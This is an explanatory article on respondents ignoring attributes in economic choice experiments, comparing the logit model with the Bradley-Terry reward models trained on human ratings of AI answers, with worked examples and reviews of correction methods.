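# Ignored attributes and shortcuts in survey choices and in ratings of AI answers

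## How choices are turned into preference weights

A choice experiment is a survey in which people repeatedly choose between options that differ in a few listed features, or attributes, such as price or travel time. Economists fit a statistical model to the choices to estimate a weight for each attribute, which they can use to put a value on a faster bus or a cleaner river. Companies that build AI systems collect the same kind of data. They show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and use the results to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score.

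Both methods assume that the person choosing weighed everything that mattered, which is often untrue. People skip attributes, decide on one attribute alone or tire halfway through, and people who compare AI answers tend to favour long, neatly formatted or confident ones. These shortcuts affect the estimated weights, and their effects can look just like preferences.

In a simple choice experiment about buses, bus A takes 30 minutes and costs €3, while bus B takes 20 minutes and costs €4. The respondent (the person answering the survey) picks one, then does the same for a series of other pairs with different times and fares.

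*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical comparison of AI answers. A student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer recommends a polite acknowledgement with a reasonable explanation and includes a short draft. The other tells the student to say they were busy and adds that professors have to deal with it. A rater (someone who compares or scores AI answers) marks the polite answer as better.

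### Utility and the logit formula

The usual model of such choices is the random utility model. Each option has a utility for the person choosing, and the person picks the option with the highest. The researcher cannot observe utility, so the model splits it into a part that depends on the recorded attributes and a random error that stands for everything else:

$$U_j = V_j + \varepsilon_j, \qquad V_j = \beta_{\text{time}}\,\text{time}_j + \beta_{\text{fare}}\,\text{fare}_j$$

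The $\beta$s are the weights. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the probability of choosing B over A takes a simple form, the logit model:

$$P(B) = \frac{e^{V_B}}{e^{V_A}+e^{V_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_B-V_A)}}$$

Suppose the weights are −0.1 per minute and −0.5 per euro. Bus A then scores −0.1 × 30 − 0.5 × 3 = −4.5 and bus B scores −4.0. The difference is 0.5, so the probability of choosing B is 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or about 62%.

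Estimation works in the opposite direction, from choices to weights. Suppose 62% of respondents take B in the task above, and the share falls to 38% when the researcher raises B's fare to €6. The logarithm of the odds is about 0.5 at the original fare and −0.5 at the higher one. So ten minutes saved, less one euro, is worth 0.5, and ten minutes saved, less three euros, is worth −0.5. Solving these two equations gives a weight of 0.5 for a euro and 0.1 for a minute. Real data never fit this neatly, so researchers apply the same logic by looking for the weights that make the whole set of observed choices most probable.

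The second task was necessary to estimate separate weights for time and fare. With only the first task, or with a survey in which every ten minutes saved added exactly one euro to the fare, the data would determine only their combined effect.

### The scale parameter

The formula above hides a number. In its general version a scale parameter, $\mu$, multiplies the whole difference in utility:

$$P(B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu(V_B-V_A)}}$$

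TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a course on travel demand, gives the variance of the error as $\pi^2/(6\mu^2)$, so a large $\mu$ means little randomness. With the same bus weights, $\mu = 4$ raises the probability of choosing B from 62% to 88%, while $\mu = 0.2$ lowers it to 52%.

Bierlaire points out in *Derivation of the logit model* that choice data identify only the products $\mu\beta$, not $\mu$ and the weights $\beta$ separately. Researchers therefore usually set $\mu$ to 1 and estimate the rest. This is harmless within one homogeneous data set but can mislead when weights are compared across several. If one survey yields a time weight of −0.1 and another −0.2, the second group may care twice as much about time, or it may have the same tastes and have answered more carefully.

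Mariel, Hoyos and colleagues (2021), in *Environmental Valuation with Discrete Choice Experiments*, tell researchers to control for scale when they combine data sets. They also warn against reading too much into an estimated difference in scale between people. The difference might reflect how consistently people choose, but a separate scale parameter will also pick up anything else that makes a person's weights larger or smaller together.

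### Willingness to pay

Ratios of weights escape this problem, because $\mu$ cancels. The ratio economists most often want is willingness to pay, the money a person would give up for one more unit of an attribute:

$$\text{WTP} = -\frac{\beta_{\text{time}}}{\beta_{\text{fare}}} = -\frac{-0.1}{-0.5} = -0.20$$

The sign is negative because the respondent dislikes extra time on the bus. The respondent would pay 20 cents to avoid a minute of travel, or €12 to avoid an hour. The ten minutes that bus B saves are worth €2 and cost €1, so B is the favourite.

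This number depends on the model as well as the data. Leamer and Lustig, in *Inferences from stated preference surveys when some respondents do not compare costs*, observe that estimates from environmental surveys depend mainly on how the share of people choosing an improvement falls as its cost rises. Converting that share into a money value takes a formal model of choice. The result is very sensitive to the cost weight because that weight is the denominator. If the fare weight had been −0.05 instead of −0.5, the same time weight would have implied €120 an hour. Respondents who ignore fares move the fare weight toward zero and so raise the estimate.

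### The same formula for AI answers

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ for a request $x$:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

This is exactly the two-option logit, with a score $r$ in place of $V$. Zeng and colleagues derive it from the same assumption of utility plus independent Gumbel errors. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) do the same in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, but include a noise scale (the inverse of $\mu$) before setting it to 1.

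In the bus survey, the score is a weighted sum of two numbers that the researcher entered. In a common design for reward models, a language model converts the request and the answer into a long list of numerical features, and a small final layer turns those into the score. If that layer is linear, the score is again a weighted sum, but of features that training produced and nobody named. The features also limit what the model can learn. Dong and colleagues show that two answers with identical features must get identical scores, even if raters judge them differently.

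The formula also depends only on differences in score, so adding 10 to every score changes no probability. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, conclude that such a model can rank answers but cannot show whether the best one is any good. Their remedy, taken from the economics of choice, is to let the rater reject all the answers and to fix the score of that rejection at zero. Choice experiments often already let people buy nothing or keep things as they are.

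Comparisons of AI answers don't include a price, so researchers can't cancel out the scale by calculating willingness to pay. If careful raters judge one batch of answers and careless raters judge another, the scores for the second batch will be closer together even if both groups want the same things.

### What both models take for granted

To read the fitted weights as preferences, one has to assume that people considered every attribute that mattered to them and behaved the same way in the last task as in the first. One also has to assume that their choices were compensatory, meaning that enough of one attribute could make up for less of another.

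In the bus example, a respondent who never looks at the fare breaks the requirement of full consideration. Economists call this attribute non-attendance. With a time weight of −0.1, she takes bus B with probability 73%, whether it costs €4 or €40. She also breaks the requirement of compensation, at least for the fare, because no discount on the slower bus would make her more likely to take it.

A respondent who always chooses the faster bus and uses fares only to break ties has still read all the information shown. He follows a lexicographic rule, which violates only the assumption of compensation, that a better level of one attribute can make up for a worse level of another. Elimination by aspects, such as ruling out any bus above €5 before comparing the rest, also violates only this assumption.

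Tiredness can make a respondent's choices unstable across tasks. If she weighs time against money in the early tasks but clicks almost at random in the late ones, her scale parameter in effect shrinks. She may also start to skip attributes, which changes the weights themselves.

Raters who judge an answer by its length or tone have usually not considered its content fully, so they violate the same requirement as the woman who ignores fares. Unlike her, they use length or tone as a substitute for what they neglect.

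Few economists test whether respondents ignored some attributes, the best known of these failures. Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead (2026), in *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research*, reviewed 70 choice-experiment articles published between 2021 and 2025 in six environmental and resource economics journals. All 70 had data that would have supported such a test, but three quarters did not mention the subject.

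The simplest versions of both models also give everyone the same weights. People often differ in how much they value an attribute (taste heterogeneity), so economists have long had ways to relax this assumption. A reward model with one score per answer is less able to represent these differences. Dong and colleagues give an example with three answers, in which two thirds of judgements favour the first over the second, two thirds the second over the third, and two thirds the third over the first. No set of scores can reproduce this pattern, because all three differences in score would have to be positive, but they must add up to zero. Three raters with consistent rankings can produce the pattern if one ranks the answers 1-2-3, another 2-3-1 and the last 3-1-2.

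### Listed and unlisted attributes

For all that the mathematics is shared, the two tasks put very different things in front of the person choosing.

The example survey in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Design, Implement, and Analyze a Discrete Choice Experiment* (Pérez-Troncoso, 2020) describes a medicine by five attributes: efficacy, side effects, frequency of the dose, pill or injection, and price. With two or three levels each, these make 108 possible medicines and 5,778 possible pairs. Nobody can answer that many questions, so a search algorithm picks 16 tasks that should give the most precise weights. Good designs keep the attributes close to uncorrelated and show each level about equally often. The second bus task separated two attributes in this way on a small scale, by changing the fare but not the time.

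No one designs a pair of AI answers in this way. Of the two replies to the student, the better one is more polite and more professional, and it includes a draft ready to send, but it is also longer, at 40 words against 15. A rater who thought about tact and a rater who glanced at the length would choose the same answer, and their data would be identical. The same problem arises in the bus survey where time and fare always change together, except that AI answers can differ in endless ways at once, and nobody has listed them.

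Attributes also differ in how long they take to assess. A respondent can read a fare in a second, but checking whether a page of medical advice is correct can take a rater an hour, and some raters could not do it in a week. Length, formatting and a confident tone are surface cues. Raters see them at once, and they are often a good enough guide to quality that raters are tempted to rely on them.

Ignoring an attribute therefore usually affects the weights differently in surveys and in ratings of AI answers. When a survey respondent ignores the fare, its weight shrinks towards zero, and the researcher can at least notice that it looks too small because the fare is a column in the data. The ratings data has no accuracy column to check, and a rater who ignores accuracy instead adds weight to whatever they used as a substitute.

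Suppose the longer answer is also the more accurate one in 70% of pairs, and a hurried rater always picks the longer. He will agree 70% of the time with a careful expert who picks the more accurate answer, which looks respectable. But length predicts all of his choices and accuracy only 70% of them, so a reward model trained on his data is likely to score answers by length. Length is also much easier for a network to extract from a text than accuracy.

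The two cases overlap. A survey respondent who ignores travel time may give the fare more weight, and a rater of AI answers who neglects accuracy gives it no weight, even if nobody can see this.

### Why people take shortcuts

The standard explanation is bounded rationality, an idea that goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1953) set out to describe rational choice by organisms with limited ability to compute. The better-known 1955 version opens with the "economic man" of traditional theory, who has clear and extensive knowledge of his situation, stable preferences, and the skill to work out which action serves him best. Simon doubted that this figure was a sound basis for theory. People have limited time, information and computing power, and they often settle for an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing.

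Ignoring an attribute can be a sensible way for survey respondents to save effort, so they should take more shortcuts as tasks get harder. Mariel and colleagues report that shortcuts are more common in experiments with many attributes, levels and alternatives. If the same is true of people rating AI answers, surface cues should affect their ratings most when the answers are long and technical.

A weight near zero can have causes other than limited effort. Mariel and colleagues also mention respondents who disregard levels they find unrealistic and respondents who have no interest in the attribute. The cause matters for any attempt at correction, because zero is the right weight for a passenger whose employer pays for the ticket but the wrong one for someone who cares about money and skipped the fare to save effort. A preference for length is ambiguous in the same way. Some long answers are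 better for being long, and the choices alone do not show whether a rater valued what the length added or used length as a shortcut.

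## What ignored attributes do to the estimated weights

Economists had long suspected that respondents skip some attributes, but kept fitting models as if nobody did. Hensher, Rose and Greene (2005), in *The implications on willingness to pay of respondents ignoring specific attributes*, were among the first to test the consequences. They had car commuters in Sydney choose between versions of their trip, then asked them which attributes they had ignored. They then refitted the model with each commuter's weights for the ignored attributes set to zero.

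*Information Processing Strategies in Stated Choice Studies* (Hensher 2004), an early draft, reports on 502 usable interviews in which each commuter saw between three and six attributes. The shortest version listed total travel time, the uncertainty of that time and total cost. The longest split travel time into free-flowing, slow and stop-start traffic, and split cost into tolls and running costs. Among commuters who saw only three attributes, 39% said they had ignored the cost and 42% the uncertainty.

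Setting an attribute's weight to zero for people who ignored it made all three cost weights 19% to 39% larger, because the estimates now came only from people who had looked at the costs. Most of the weights on travel time hardly changed. The value of saving an hour in free-flowing traffic therefore fell from $11.18 to $9.39, and the value of saving an hour in slow or stop-start traffic fell from $11.94 to $8.28.

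Hensher concludes that the usual model overstates the value of time by 6% to 44%, depending on the kind of time. The 6% figure, which is for total travel time, looks like a mistake. The draft's weights give 6% only if one divides both models' time weights by the same cost weight. Dividing each time weight by the total-cost weight from its own model gives an overstatement of about 48%.

### Working through the bias

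Suppose two options differ only in cost, by €1. Of the respondents, 70% have a cost weight of −1, so each of them picks the cheaper option with probability 1/(1 + e^−1), or 73.1%. The other 30% ignore cost and pick it half the time. The share of the whole sample that picks the cheaper option is

$$0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.662$$

A researcher who assumes that everyone has the same weight looks for the one that makes the logit formula produce 66.2%:

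$$\beta_{\text{cost}} = -\ln\frac{0.662}{0.338} \approx -0.67$$

Nobody in the sample has the estimated cost weight of 0.67. If everyone gives quality a weight of 1, the researcher will calculate a willingness to pay of 1/0.67, or about €1.49, for a unit of quality. The 70% who looked at the cost would pay €1.

The estimate is close to the average weight of −0.7 here, but it moves further from that average as the price difference grows. With a difference of €5, the people who consider cost pick the cheaper option 99% of the time and the others still pick it half the time, so it is chosen about 85% of the time overall. The logit formula turns this into a weight of only −0.34 per euro, and willingness to pay rises to €2.94. The size of the bias therefore depends partly on the prices the researcher chose to show.

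Ignoring quality has the opposite effect, because quality is in the ratio's numerator. The table extends the example. Each weight comes from a task in which the options differ only in that attribute, by one unit.

| Who ignores what | Quality weight | Cost weight | Estimated willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | −1 | €1.00 |
| 30% ignore cost | 1 | −0.67 | €1.49 |
| 30% ignore quality | 0.67 | −1 | €0.67 |
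| The same 30% ignore both | 0.67 | −0.67 | €1.00 |
| 30% ignore cost and 50% ignore quality | 0.47 | −0.67 | €0.70 |

Correcting for ignored cost alone lowers willingness to pay, correcting for an ignored benefit alone raises it, and correcting for both can raise or lower it. Lew and Whitehead set out this rule in *Attribute Non-attendance in Choice Experiments of Marine Ecosystem Goods and Services* (2020).

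Calling €1 the true value in the second row assumes that the people who ignored cost would have traded like the others if they had looked at it. The same two economists, Lew and Whitehead, point out in a longer review, *Attribute Non-Attendance as an Information Processing Strategy in Stated Preference Choice Experiments*, that a person who ignores cost is not trading money for anything, so her choices reveal no willingness to pay.

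The weight of −0.67 still correctly predicts that 66% of this sample will choose the cheaper option when the difference is €1. A bus company could use it to forecast ticket sales at similar fares and with similar passengers, but it isn't good enough for a government that wants to know what a faster bus is worth to people.

### How common it is

Hindsley and colleagues summarise three reviews published since 2020. In the first, Lew and Whitehead found 86 empirical articles from 2009 to 2019 that focused on ignored attributes, 37 of them in environmental and resource economics. In nearly all of the 37, allowing for ignored attributes changed the weights, usually moving them further from zero.

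The other two reviews' estimates of how many people ignore cost look hard to reconcile. Gonçalves, Lourenço-Gomes and Pinto (2022) covered 20 environmental studies and found that between 60% and 90% of respondents ignored it. Petrolia and Hwang, in an unpublished review of 32 articles, found an average of 30%, with a range from zero to 78%. On average, 47% of respondents in their articles considered everything and 42% ignored at least one attribute other than cost. The three averages add up to more than 100% because some people ignored both cost and another attribute. If all three come from the same articles, about a fifth of respondents did so.

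The two reviews covered different sets of studies, and the ways of measuring whether people ignored an attribute also vary a lot. According to Lew and Whitehead's longer review, some surveys ask people after every task whether they ignored an attribute, and others ask only once at the end. Some offer a scale from "never" to "always", so the researcher has to decide how often a person must neglect an attribute to count as ignoring it.

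Other researchers don't ask, and instead infer from the choices what share of people ignored an attribute, usually with a model in which each person gives the attribute either the common weight or a weight of exactly zero. Someone who cares a little about cost fits neither description, and the model may count her among the people who ignored it. Hess and others (2013), whose work Lew and Whitehead describe, re-examined three data sets with models that allowed for weak preferences, and estimated less ignoring in all three.

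In a 2006 study, Hensher found that people reported ignoring more attributes when the survey design was more complex. The share of people who ignore an attribute in a survey with three attributes is therefore a poor estimate of the share in a survey with eight.

All of these figures come from researchers who looked for ignored attributes, often because they had reason to expect them, so the average across all choice experiments could be lower. But even in the review with the lower figure, nearly a third of respondents ignored cost, about the same share as in the worked example.

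### How much the estimates change

Lew and Whitehead also tried to measure the effect on willingness to pay. They found 14 articles with clean comparisons, ten on the environment and four on food, and for each value they divided the ordinary estimate by the corrected one. The 101 ratios averaged 2.08, so the ordinary estimates were on average about twice as high as the corrected ones. Without five extreme ratios, the average was 1.69.

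An average of ratios exaggerates this kind of difference, since a doubling and a halving average to 1.25 rather than 1. The average also varied greatly by subject. It was 1.93 for the environment but 1.04 for food, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Perhaps people who choose groceries every week are used to looking at prices, though four articles are too few to tell.

Gonçalves and colleagues found a similar split among their environmental studies. In 45% of them, the model that allowed for ignored attributes fitted better and lowered estimated willingness to pay by about half. Another 20% had mixed results, and 20% showed no difference.

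The size of the correction can depend on how researchers identify the ignored attributes. Zhang, Fang and Gao (2020), whose study Lew and Whitehead summarise, asked restaurant customers in China about imported salmon. The ordinary estimates were on average 2.69 times as high as those corrected with the customers' own reports of what they had ignored. The ratio was 1.34 when the researchers inferred the ignored attributes from the customers' choices instead.

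### Two surveys analysed again

Hindsley and colleagues reanalyzed two older surveys to show the effect of a simple correction. In both, their model splits respondents into a class that uses every attribute and a class that uses none, and estimates the size of each class from the respondents' choices.

The first survey asked 906 people in and around two Florida counties to vote on plans for Sarasota Bay. Each task offered the current conditions and two plans, which differed in wetlands, oyster beds, seagrass, artificial reefs, new parks and a one-time tax of between $5 and $350. The model put 74% of respondents in the class that used every attribute and 26% in the class that used none. The tax weight was about 50% larger than in the ordinary model and the other weights were 20% to 28% larger, so estimated willingness to pay fell by 15% to 20%. The value of one new park, for example, fell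 from $124 to $101.

The second survey asked 485 anglers in Georgia and the Carolinas to choose between charter fishing trips costing $400 to $1,400. The trips also differed in length, boat size, how many fish of each kind an angler could keep, and whether the captain had a known reputation. Here the split was 55% to 45%. The weight of the fee grew by 57%, much as the tax weight had, but this time several other weights grew more. The weight of a captain with a known reputation more than doubled, which raised willingness to pay for one from $372 to $513.

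Four of the seven values rose, including those for three of the four catch limits. The value of a full-day trip fell from $424 to $338. The values for king mackerel and a larger boat also fell, though the value of the larger boat was not clearly different from zero in either model.

The direction varies because an attribute's value depends on its weight relative to the fee weight. If the fee weight grows by 57%, an attribute's value falls if its own weight grows by less than 57% and rises if it grows by more. An analyst therefore cannot remove the bias from ignored attributes with a standard discount. Taking 15% to 20% off the fishing values, based on the Sarasota Bay results, would have moved most of them in the wrong direction.

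Both results are odd, though, because people who use no attributes correspond to the fourth row of the table, where both weights shrink together and willingness to pay stays the same. Removing these people should have made all the weights grow by about the same proportion. The uneven growth suggests that dividing respondents into those who use every attribute and those who use none is only a rough description, and that some of them probably ignored one or two. Hindsley and colleagues present the models as a first step and do not claim that they are the best possible.

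The changes in Sarasota Bay are also small relative to the estimates' uncertainty. The value of an acre of wetlands fell by $4.74, less than the original estimate's standard error of $6.46. The increase in the value of a known captain was much larger, at $141 against a standard error of $39.

A better test is to compare the corrected values with what people do when they spend their own money. Hindsley and co-authors did this in 2023, using similar survey data on fishing and records of real trips. The survey and the trips implied very different willingness to pay, and allowing for ignored attributes narrowed the gap. This is some evidence that the correction removes a real error, at least in recreational fishing.

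### Ignored cost and ignored scope

In environmental surveys, economists worry about scope as much as cost. Scope is how much of the good a plan delivers, such as 10 or 1,000 acres of restored prairie. Hindsley and colleagues describe two recent studies that estimated how many people ignored each attribute.

Li and Ando (2023) studied the restoration of tallgrass prairie. Their model put 40% of respondents in a class that ignored only cost, 14% in one that ignored only scope and 11% in one that ignored both. The other 35% considered both. The ordinary model overstated willingness to pay, as one would expect when far more people ignore cost than scope.

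Whitehead, Howard and Cornicelli (2025) found the reverse pattern among people valuing the recreational fisheries of the Great Lakes: 14% ignored cost alone, 31% ignored scope alone and 11% ignored both. Correcting for the ignored attributes lowered estimated willingness to pay for small improvements and raised it for large ones.

This makes sense if willingness to pay is a line that rises with the size of the improvement. The 42% who ignored scope would choose the same way whether the improvement was small or large, so including them flattens the line. The flatter line can be too high for small improvements and too low for large ones, so a single survey can both overestimate and underestimate willingness to pay for the same good.

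Critics of these surveys have long objected that people promise more money than they would really pay (hypothetical bias) and offer nearly the same amount for a small improvement as for a large one (insensitivity to scope). Whitehead, Howard and Cornicelli attribute part of the first problem to respondents who never considered the cost, and part of the second to respondents who never considered the size of the improvement.

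### How few studies check

Only these two of the 70 recent articles that Hindsley and colleagues reviewed made ignored attributes a main part of the analysis. In the review's table, 48 of the 70 articles (69%) never mentioned ignored attributes, nine only mentioned them, eight reported some kind of check, and five addressed them in the analysis. The review's text gives the 48 as "three quarters", which matches a total of 64 articles, not 70.

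One of the five papers simply dropped the respondents who had ignored attributes, and another used this behavior to explain how people perceived risks. A third, by Vossler, Keiser and others (2025), divided one of its samples into five groups with different weights. Two of those groups, which together made up 27% of respondents, had no statistically significant cost weight, but the paper did not test whether those people had ignored the cost.

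Hindsley and colleagues can only guess why researchers neglect this check. Researchers may regard it as optional, or think it takes more effort than it is worth. They may also believe that reminders in the survey, such as a request to think about one's budget, have already solved the problem. Some doubt that the models can distinguish ignoring an attribute from caring little about it, which is a more serious objection.

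The paper argues that the other 68 studies should all have dealt with the issue more explicitly, and that readers must assume their estimates are biased unless there is evidence otherwise. That is a stronger position than Whitehead, one of its authors, took with Lew in 2020. They thought that studies which skip the check risk biased results, but called the matter unresolved. The earlier view fits the evidence better, because the food studies showed almost no effect on average and a fifth of the environmental studies reviewed by Gonçalves and colleagues showed none. Checking is still worthwhile, because nobody can tell in advance whether ignored attributes will affect a study's estimates.

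### Why people ignore attributes

In *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, Alemu, Mørkbak and colleagues (2013) asked respondents why they had ignored attributes, and concluded that the usual practice of setting every ignored attribute's weight to zero is a mistake.

Some people ignored an attribute because it made no difference to them. Their zero weight is a real preference and belongs in the average. Suppose the 30% who ignore quality in the third row of the table really don't care about it. The average willingness to pay is then €0.70, because 70% of people would pay €1 and the rest nothing. The uncorrected estimate of €0.67 is nearly right, and correcting it to €1 would make it worse.

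Others said that they had ignored an attribute as a shortcut, to make the choices easier. Alemu and colleagues found that the attribute still had some influence on what these people chose, so they had not completely ignored it. A weight of zero is too low for them, and the data still hold useful information about what they want. Alemu and colleagues suggest treating people differently according to the reason they gave for ignoring an attribute.

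In Hensher's draft, 39% of the Sydney commuters who saw three attributes ignored total cost. Among those who saw four or more, the listed combinations of ignored attributes that include a cost add up to only about 5%. Difficulty, the explanation economists usually consider first, does not fit this pattern very well, because commuters who ignored costs mainly to save effort should have done so more often when the lists were longer. Hensher acknowledges that the study cannot show whether people ignored an attribute to cope with the task or because it was irrelevant to them.

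A respondent may also ignore an attribute in protest. Someone who thinks that polluters should pay for cleaning up a bay might refuse to consider the tax in a survey about it, even though she is careful with money elsewhere. Her indifference to the tax doesn't reflect how much she values money, and she isn't trying to save effort. In the 2011 working-paper version, Alemu and colleagues judged that such answers give essentially no information about preferences.

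Hensher, Rose and Greene (2012), in *Inferring attribute non-attendance from stated choice data*, warn that the survey itself can lead people to ignore an attribute, through the levels the researcher chooses and the range they cover. A commuter who sees a $40 toll for a road that has always been free may not believe it and may decide on travel time alone. Because she is reacting to the survey, her choice reveals little about how she would respond to a $3 toll.

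Levels that are too close together cause a different problem. If the tolls in a survey differ by only ten cents, ignoring them is a reasonable preference, but only for differences of that size. A researcher who applied the zero weight to a proposed $5 toll would predict that no driver minds paying it.

All of these people can be hard to tell apart from their choices alone, because changing the cost has little or no effect on what they pick. Sorting them as Alemu and colleagues propose requires information beyond the choices, and it works only if people can say accurately what they ignored and why.

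## Asking respondents what they ignored, and tracking their eyes

The simplest way to find out what people ignored is to ask them. *Using conditioning on observed choices to retrieve individual-specific attribute processing strategies* (Hess and Hensher, 2010) analyses a Sydney survey that asked in the usual way, with one question at the end. Each of 205 non-commuting travellers made 16 choices between their current route and two hypothetical ones, then marked which of the five attributes they had ignored. About 30% said they had ignored the variability of travel time, 29% running costs and 9% the toll.

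When a single question covers all 16 choices, people who changed their approach between choices can't answer it accurately. For example, a driver may have ignored the toll when it was small but considered it when it was large. Van Loo, Nayga and colleagues (2017) list other problems in *Using Eye-Tracking to Account for Attribute Non-Attendance in Choice Experiments*. People may not remember how they chose, may understand the question differently, or may give the answer that makes them look better.

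If respondents are asked after every task, they have less to remember and can give a different answer each time. But they then know that the researcher is interested in skipped attributes, which may change how they read the next task. The extra questions also make the survey longer and more tiring.

How consistently people ignore an attribute affects the estimates. Mariel, Hoyos and Meyerhoff (2013), in *Stated or inferred attribute non-attendance?*, simulated respondents with known weights and made them ignore one of four attributes 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. When the same people ignored it in every task, only that attribute's weight came out wrong. When the ignoring was scattered at random over people and tasks, all four weights and every willingness-to-pay estimate came out wrong. The fitted model gives each person one fixed set of weights, so it can represent someone who never considers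 an attribute but not someone who considers it only in some tasks. A single question at the end of the survey cannot record this second, more damaging pattern.

A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how much an attribute mattered. Hess and Hensher suspect that some people who said they had ignored an attribute had only given it less importance, and they suggest that asking people to rate each attribute would handle this better. Researchers would still have to interpret the ratings, since one driver's 2 out of 5 may mean the same as another's 4.

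### Turning the answers into weights

The oldest method, which Hensher, Rose and Greene used in 2005, takes the answers literally. Let $d_{nk}$ be 1 if respondent $n$ says she ignored attribute $k$, and 0 otherwise. Her utility from option $j$ is then

$$V_{nj} = \sum_k (1-d_{nk})\,\beta_k\,x_{jk}$$

where $x_{jk}$ is the level of the attribute in that option. Anything she says she ignored drops out of the sum. In the simulation by Mariel and his co-authors, this removed the bias for both constant and scattered ignoring. Simulated respondents, however, report what they ignored without error.

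Hess and Hensher checked whether real people do too, by estimating two weights for each attribute:

$$V_{nj} = \sum_k \left[(1-d_{nk})\,\beta_k^{\text{considered}} + d_{nk}\,\beta_k^{\text{ignored}}\right]x_{jk}$$

If the answers were literally true, every $\beta_k^{\text{ignored}}$ would be zero. The weights in the table are averages because the model also lets weights vary within each group.

| Attribute | Share who said they ignored it | Weight among everyone else | Weight among those who said they ignored it |
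|---|---|---|---|
| Free-flowing travel time | 13% | −0.146 | −0.138 |
| Slowed travel time | 16% | −0.168 | −0.098 |
| Running costs | 29% | −0.687 | −0.338 |
| Toll | 9% | −0.915 | −0.337 |
| Variability of travel time | 30% | −0.031 | −0.029 |

All five weights in the last column differ from zero by more than chance would explain. The weights for slowed time, running costs and the toll are clearly smaller than everyone else's. The weights for free-flowing time and variability are not detectably different from everyone else's, so people who said they ignored these attributes apparently cared about them as much as the others did.

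Setting the toll's weight to zero for a driver who said she ignored it would discard the weight she still gave it. If the weights are per minute and per dollar, a driver who considered everything would pay about $11 to avoid an hour of slowed traffic, and one who said she ignored only the toll would pay about $30. With a toll weight of zero, no toll would be high enough to deter her.

Separate weights need enough people in each group, and only 18 of the 205 travellers said they had ignored the toll. Balcombe, Fraser and McSorley (2013), in *Visual Attention and Attribute Attendance in Multi-Attribute Choice Experiments*, instead multiply the weight of any attribute a person claims to have ignored by a single shrinkage factor, $\tau$, between 0 and 1:

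$$\beta_{nk} = \beta_k\,(1-d_{nk}+\tau\,d_{nk})$$

A $\tau$ of 0 sets the weight to zero, and a $\tau$ of 1 means that the answer carries no information. In their food survey, the estimated $\tau$ was 0.65, so people kept about two thirds of the usual weight on attributes they said they had ignored. Forcing $\tau$ to zero fitted the choices far worse than leaving the answers out. On the researchers' measure of fit, where higher is better, models with a zero weight averaged −372, models without the answers −323 and models with an estimated $\tau$ −315.

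In the previous section's worked example, 30% of people ignored cost and the other 70% would pay €1. Suppose instead that the 30% only say they ignored cost and really have a cost weight of −0.65. With this smaller weight, they would pay €1.54, which makes the true average €1.16. The ordinary estimate is about €1.12. Setting their cost weight to zero would lower the estimate to €1, further from the true average.

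All of these methods treat a respondent's answer about what she ignored as a fixed fact about her, like her age. But the answer and her choices probably share causes. A wealthy driver may pick the toll road every time and later say she ignored tolls, and a careless one may rush through both the choices and the follow-up question. Economists call such an answer endogenous, and using it to explain the choices can bias the estimated weights.

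Hess and Hensher point to a 2008 paper in which Hensher dealt with this by modelling what people attended to and what they chose as two related outcomes. One way to set up such a model is to give each driver an unobserved number for how much tolls matter to her. The higher the number, the more sensitive her choices are to tolls and the less likely she is to say that she ignored them. The researcher fits both relationships together, so nobody has to decide in advance what "ignored" means. But this adds the assumption that one unobserved number explains both what she chose and what she said.

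### Does the type of choice task matter?

Most choice experiments ask people to pick one option, but some ask them to rank all the options or to name the best and the worst. Some experiments are non-hypothetical, which usually means participants may have to buy something they chose. *Investigating the Effect of Attribute Non‐Attendance in Different Elicitation Formats* (2025) compared four versions: hypothetical single choice, and non-hypothetical versions of single choice, ranking and best-worst. It also compared asking about ignored attributes after each task with asking once at the end.

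Using respondents' answers about what they ignored made the models fit better, especially when the data contained a full ranking. It also significantly changed the estimates of willingness to pay, however the researchers had asked the question. But it did little to improve the models' predictions of choices outside the data used to fit them.

That last result is a reason to be cautious about the better fit. Almost any question about what matters to people will help a model explain choices they have just made, even if their answers are weak evidence of what they ignored. But in the 2023 fishing study, allowing for ignored attributes brought survey values closer to those from real trips. The two studies measured different things, and neither settles whether self-reports make a model better at describing real behaviour.

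### Recording where people look

Eye tracking doesn't rely on respondents' memory. The usual kind of eye tracker shines infrared light at the eye, films the reflections and calculates where on the screen the person is looking, typically 50 or 60 times a second (Wedel, Pieters and van der Lans, 2022, *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making*).

People see only about 1% of their field of vision sharply, so they have to point their eyes at small print to read it. The eyes jump from place to place in 20 to 40 milliseconds and take in almost nothing on the way. Between jumps they stay nearly still for about 100 to 400 milliseconds, and people pick up detail during these pauses, called fixations. Researchers draw a box, called a region of interest, around each price or label and count the fixations inside it or add up their length.

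Researchers need a threshold to identify visual non-attendance from these counts. Balcombe and colleagues showed people three food baskets at a time, one of which never changed. Comparing the other two on an attribute takes at least one look at each, so the study counted an attribute as attended only if it received at least two fixations. At 200 milliseconds each, two fixations take 0.4 seconds, which is enough to read two prices but probably not two descriptions of a health risk.

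### What people looked at and what they said

Balcombe and colleagues (2015) tracked the eyes of 40 participants aged 18 to 25 as they made 12 choices between food baskets. The baskets cost between £15 and £30 and had red, amber or green labels for salt, sugar, fat and saturated fat. Afterwards the participants said which attributes they had ignored. The researchers worried that asking after every choice might itself lead people to ignore attributes.

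Of the 40 participants, 35 failed to look properly at some attribute in at least one choice. Only six did so for the same attribute in more than half of the choices, which was the threshold for counting someone as a visual non-attender.

These eye-tracking records were only weakly related to what people said. The total number of fixations on an attribute showed no significant relationship with whether a person claimed to have ignored it. The attribute's share of the person's fixations was slightly more closely related. People who said they had considered the price gave it 16.5% of their fixations, against 11.6% for those who said they had ignored it. But self-reports explained at most about 10% of the variation in these shares, and only about 2% for salt.

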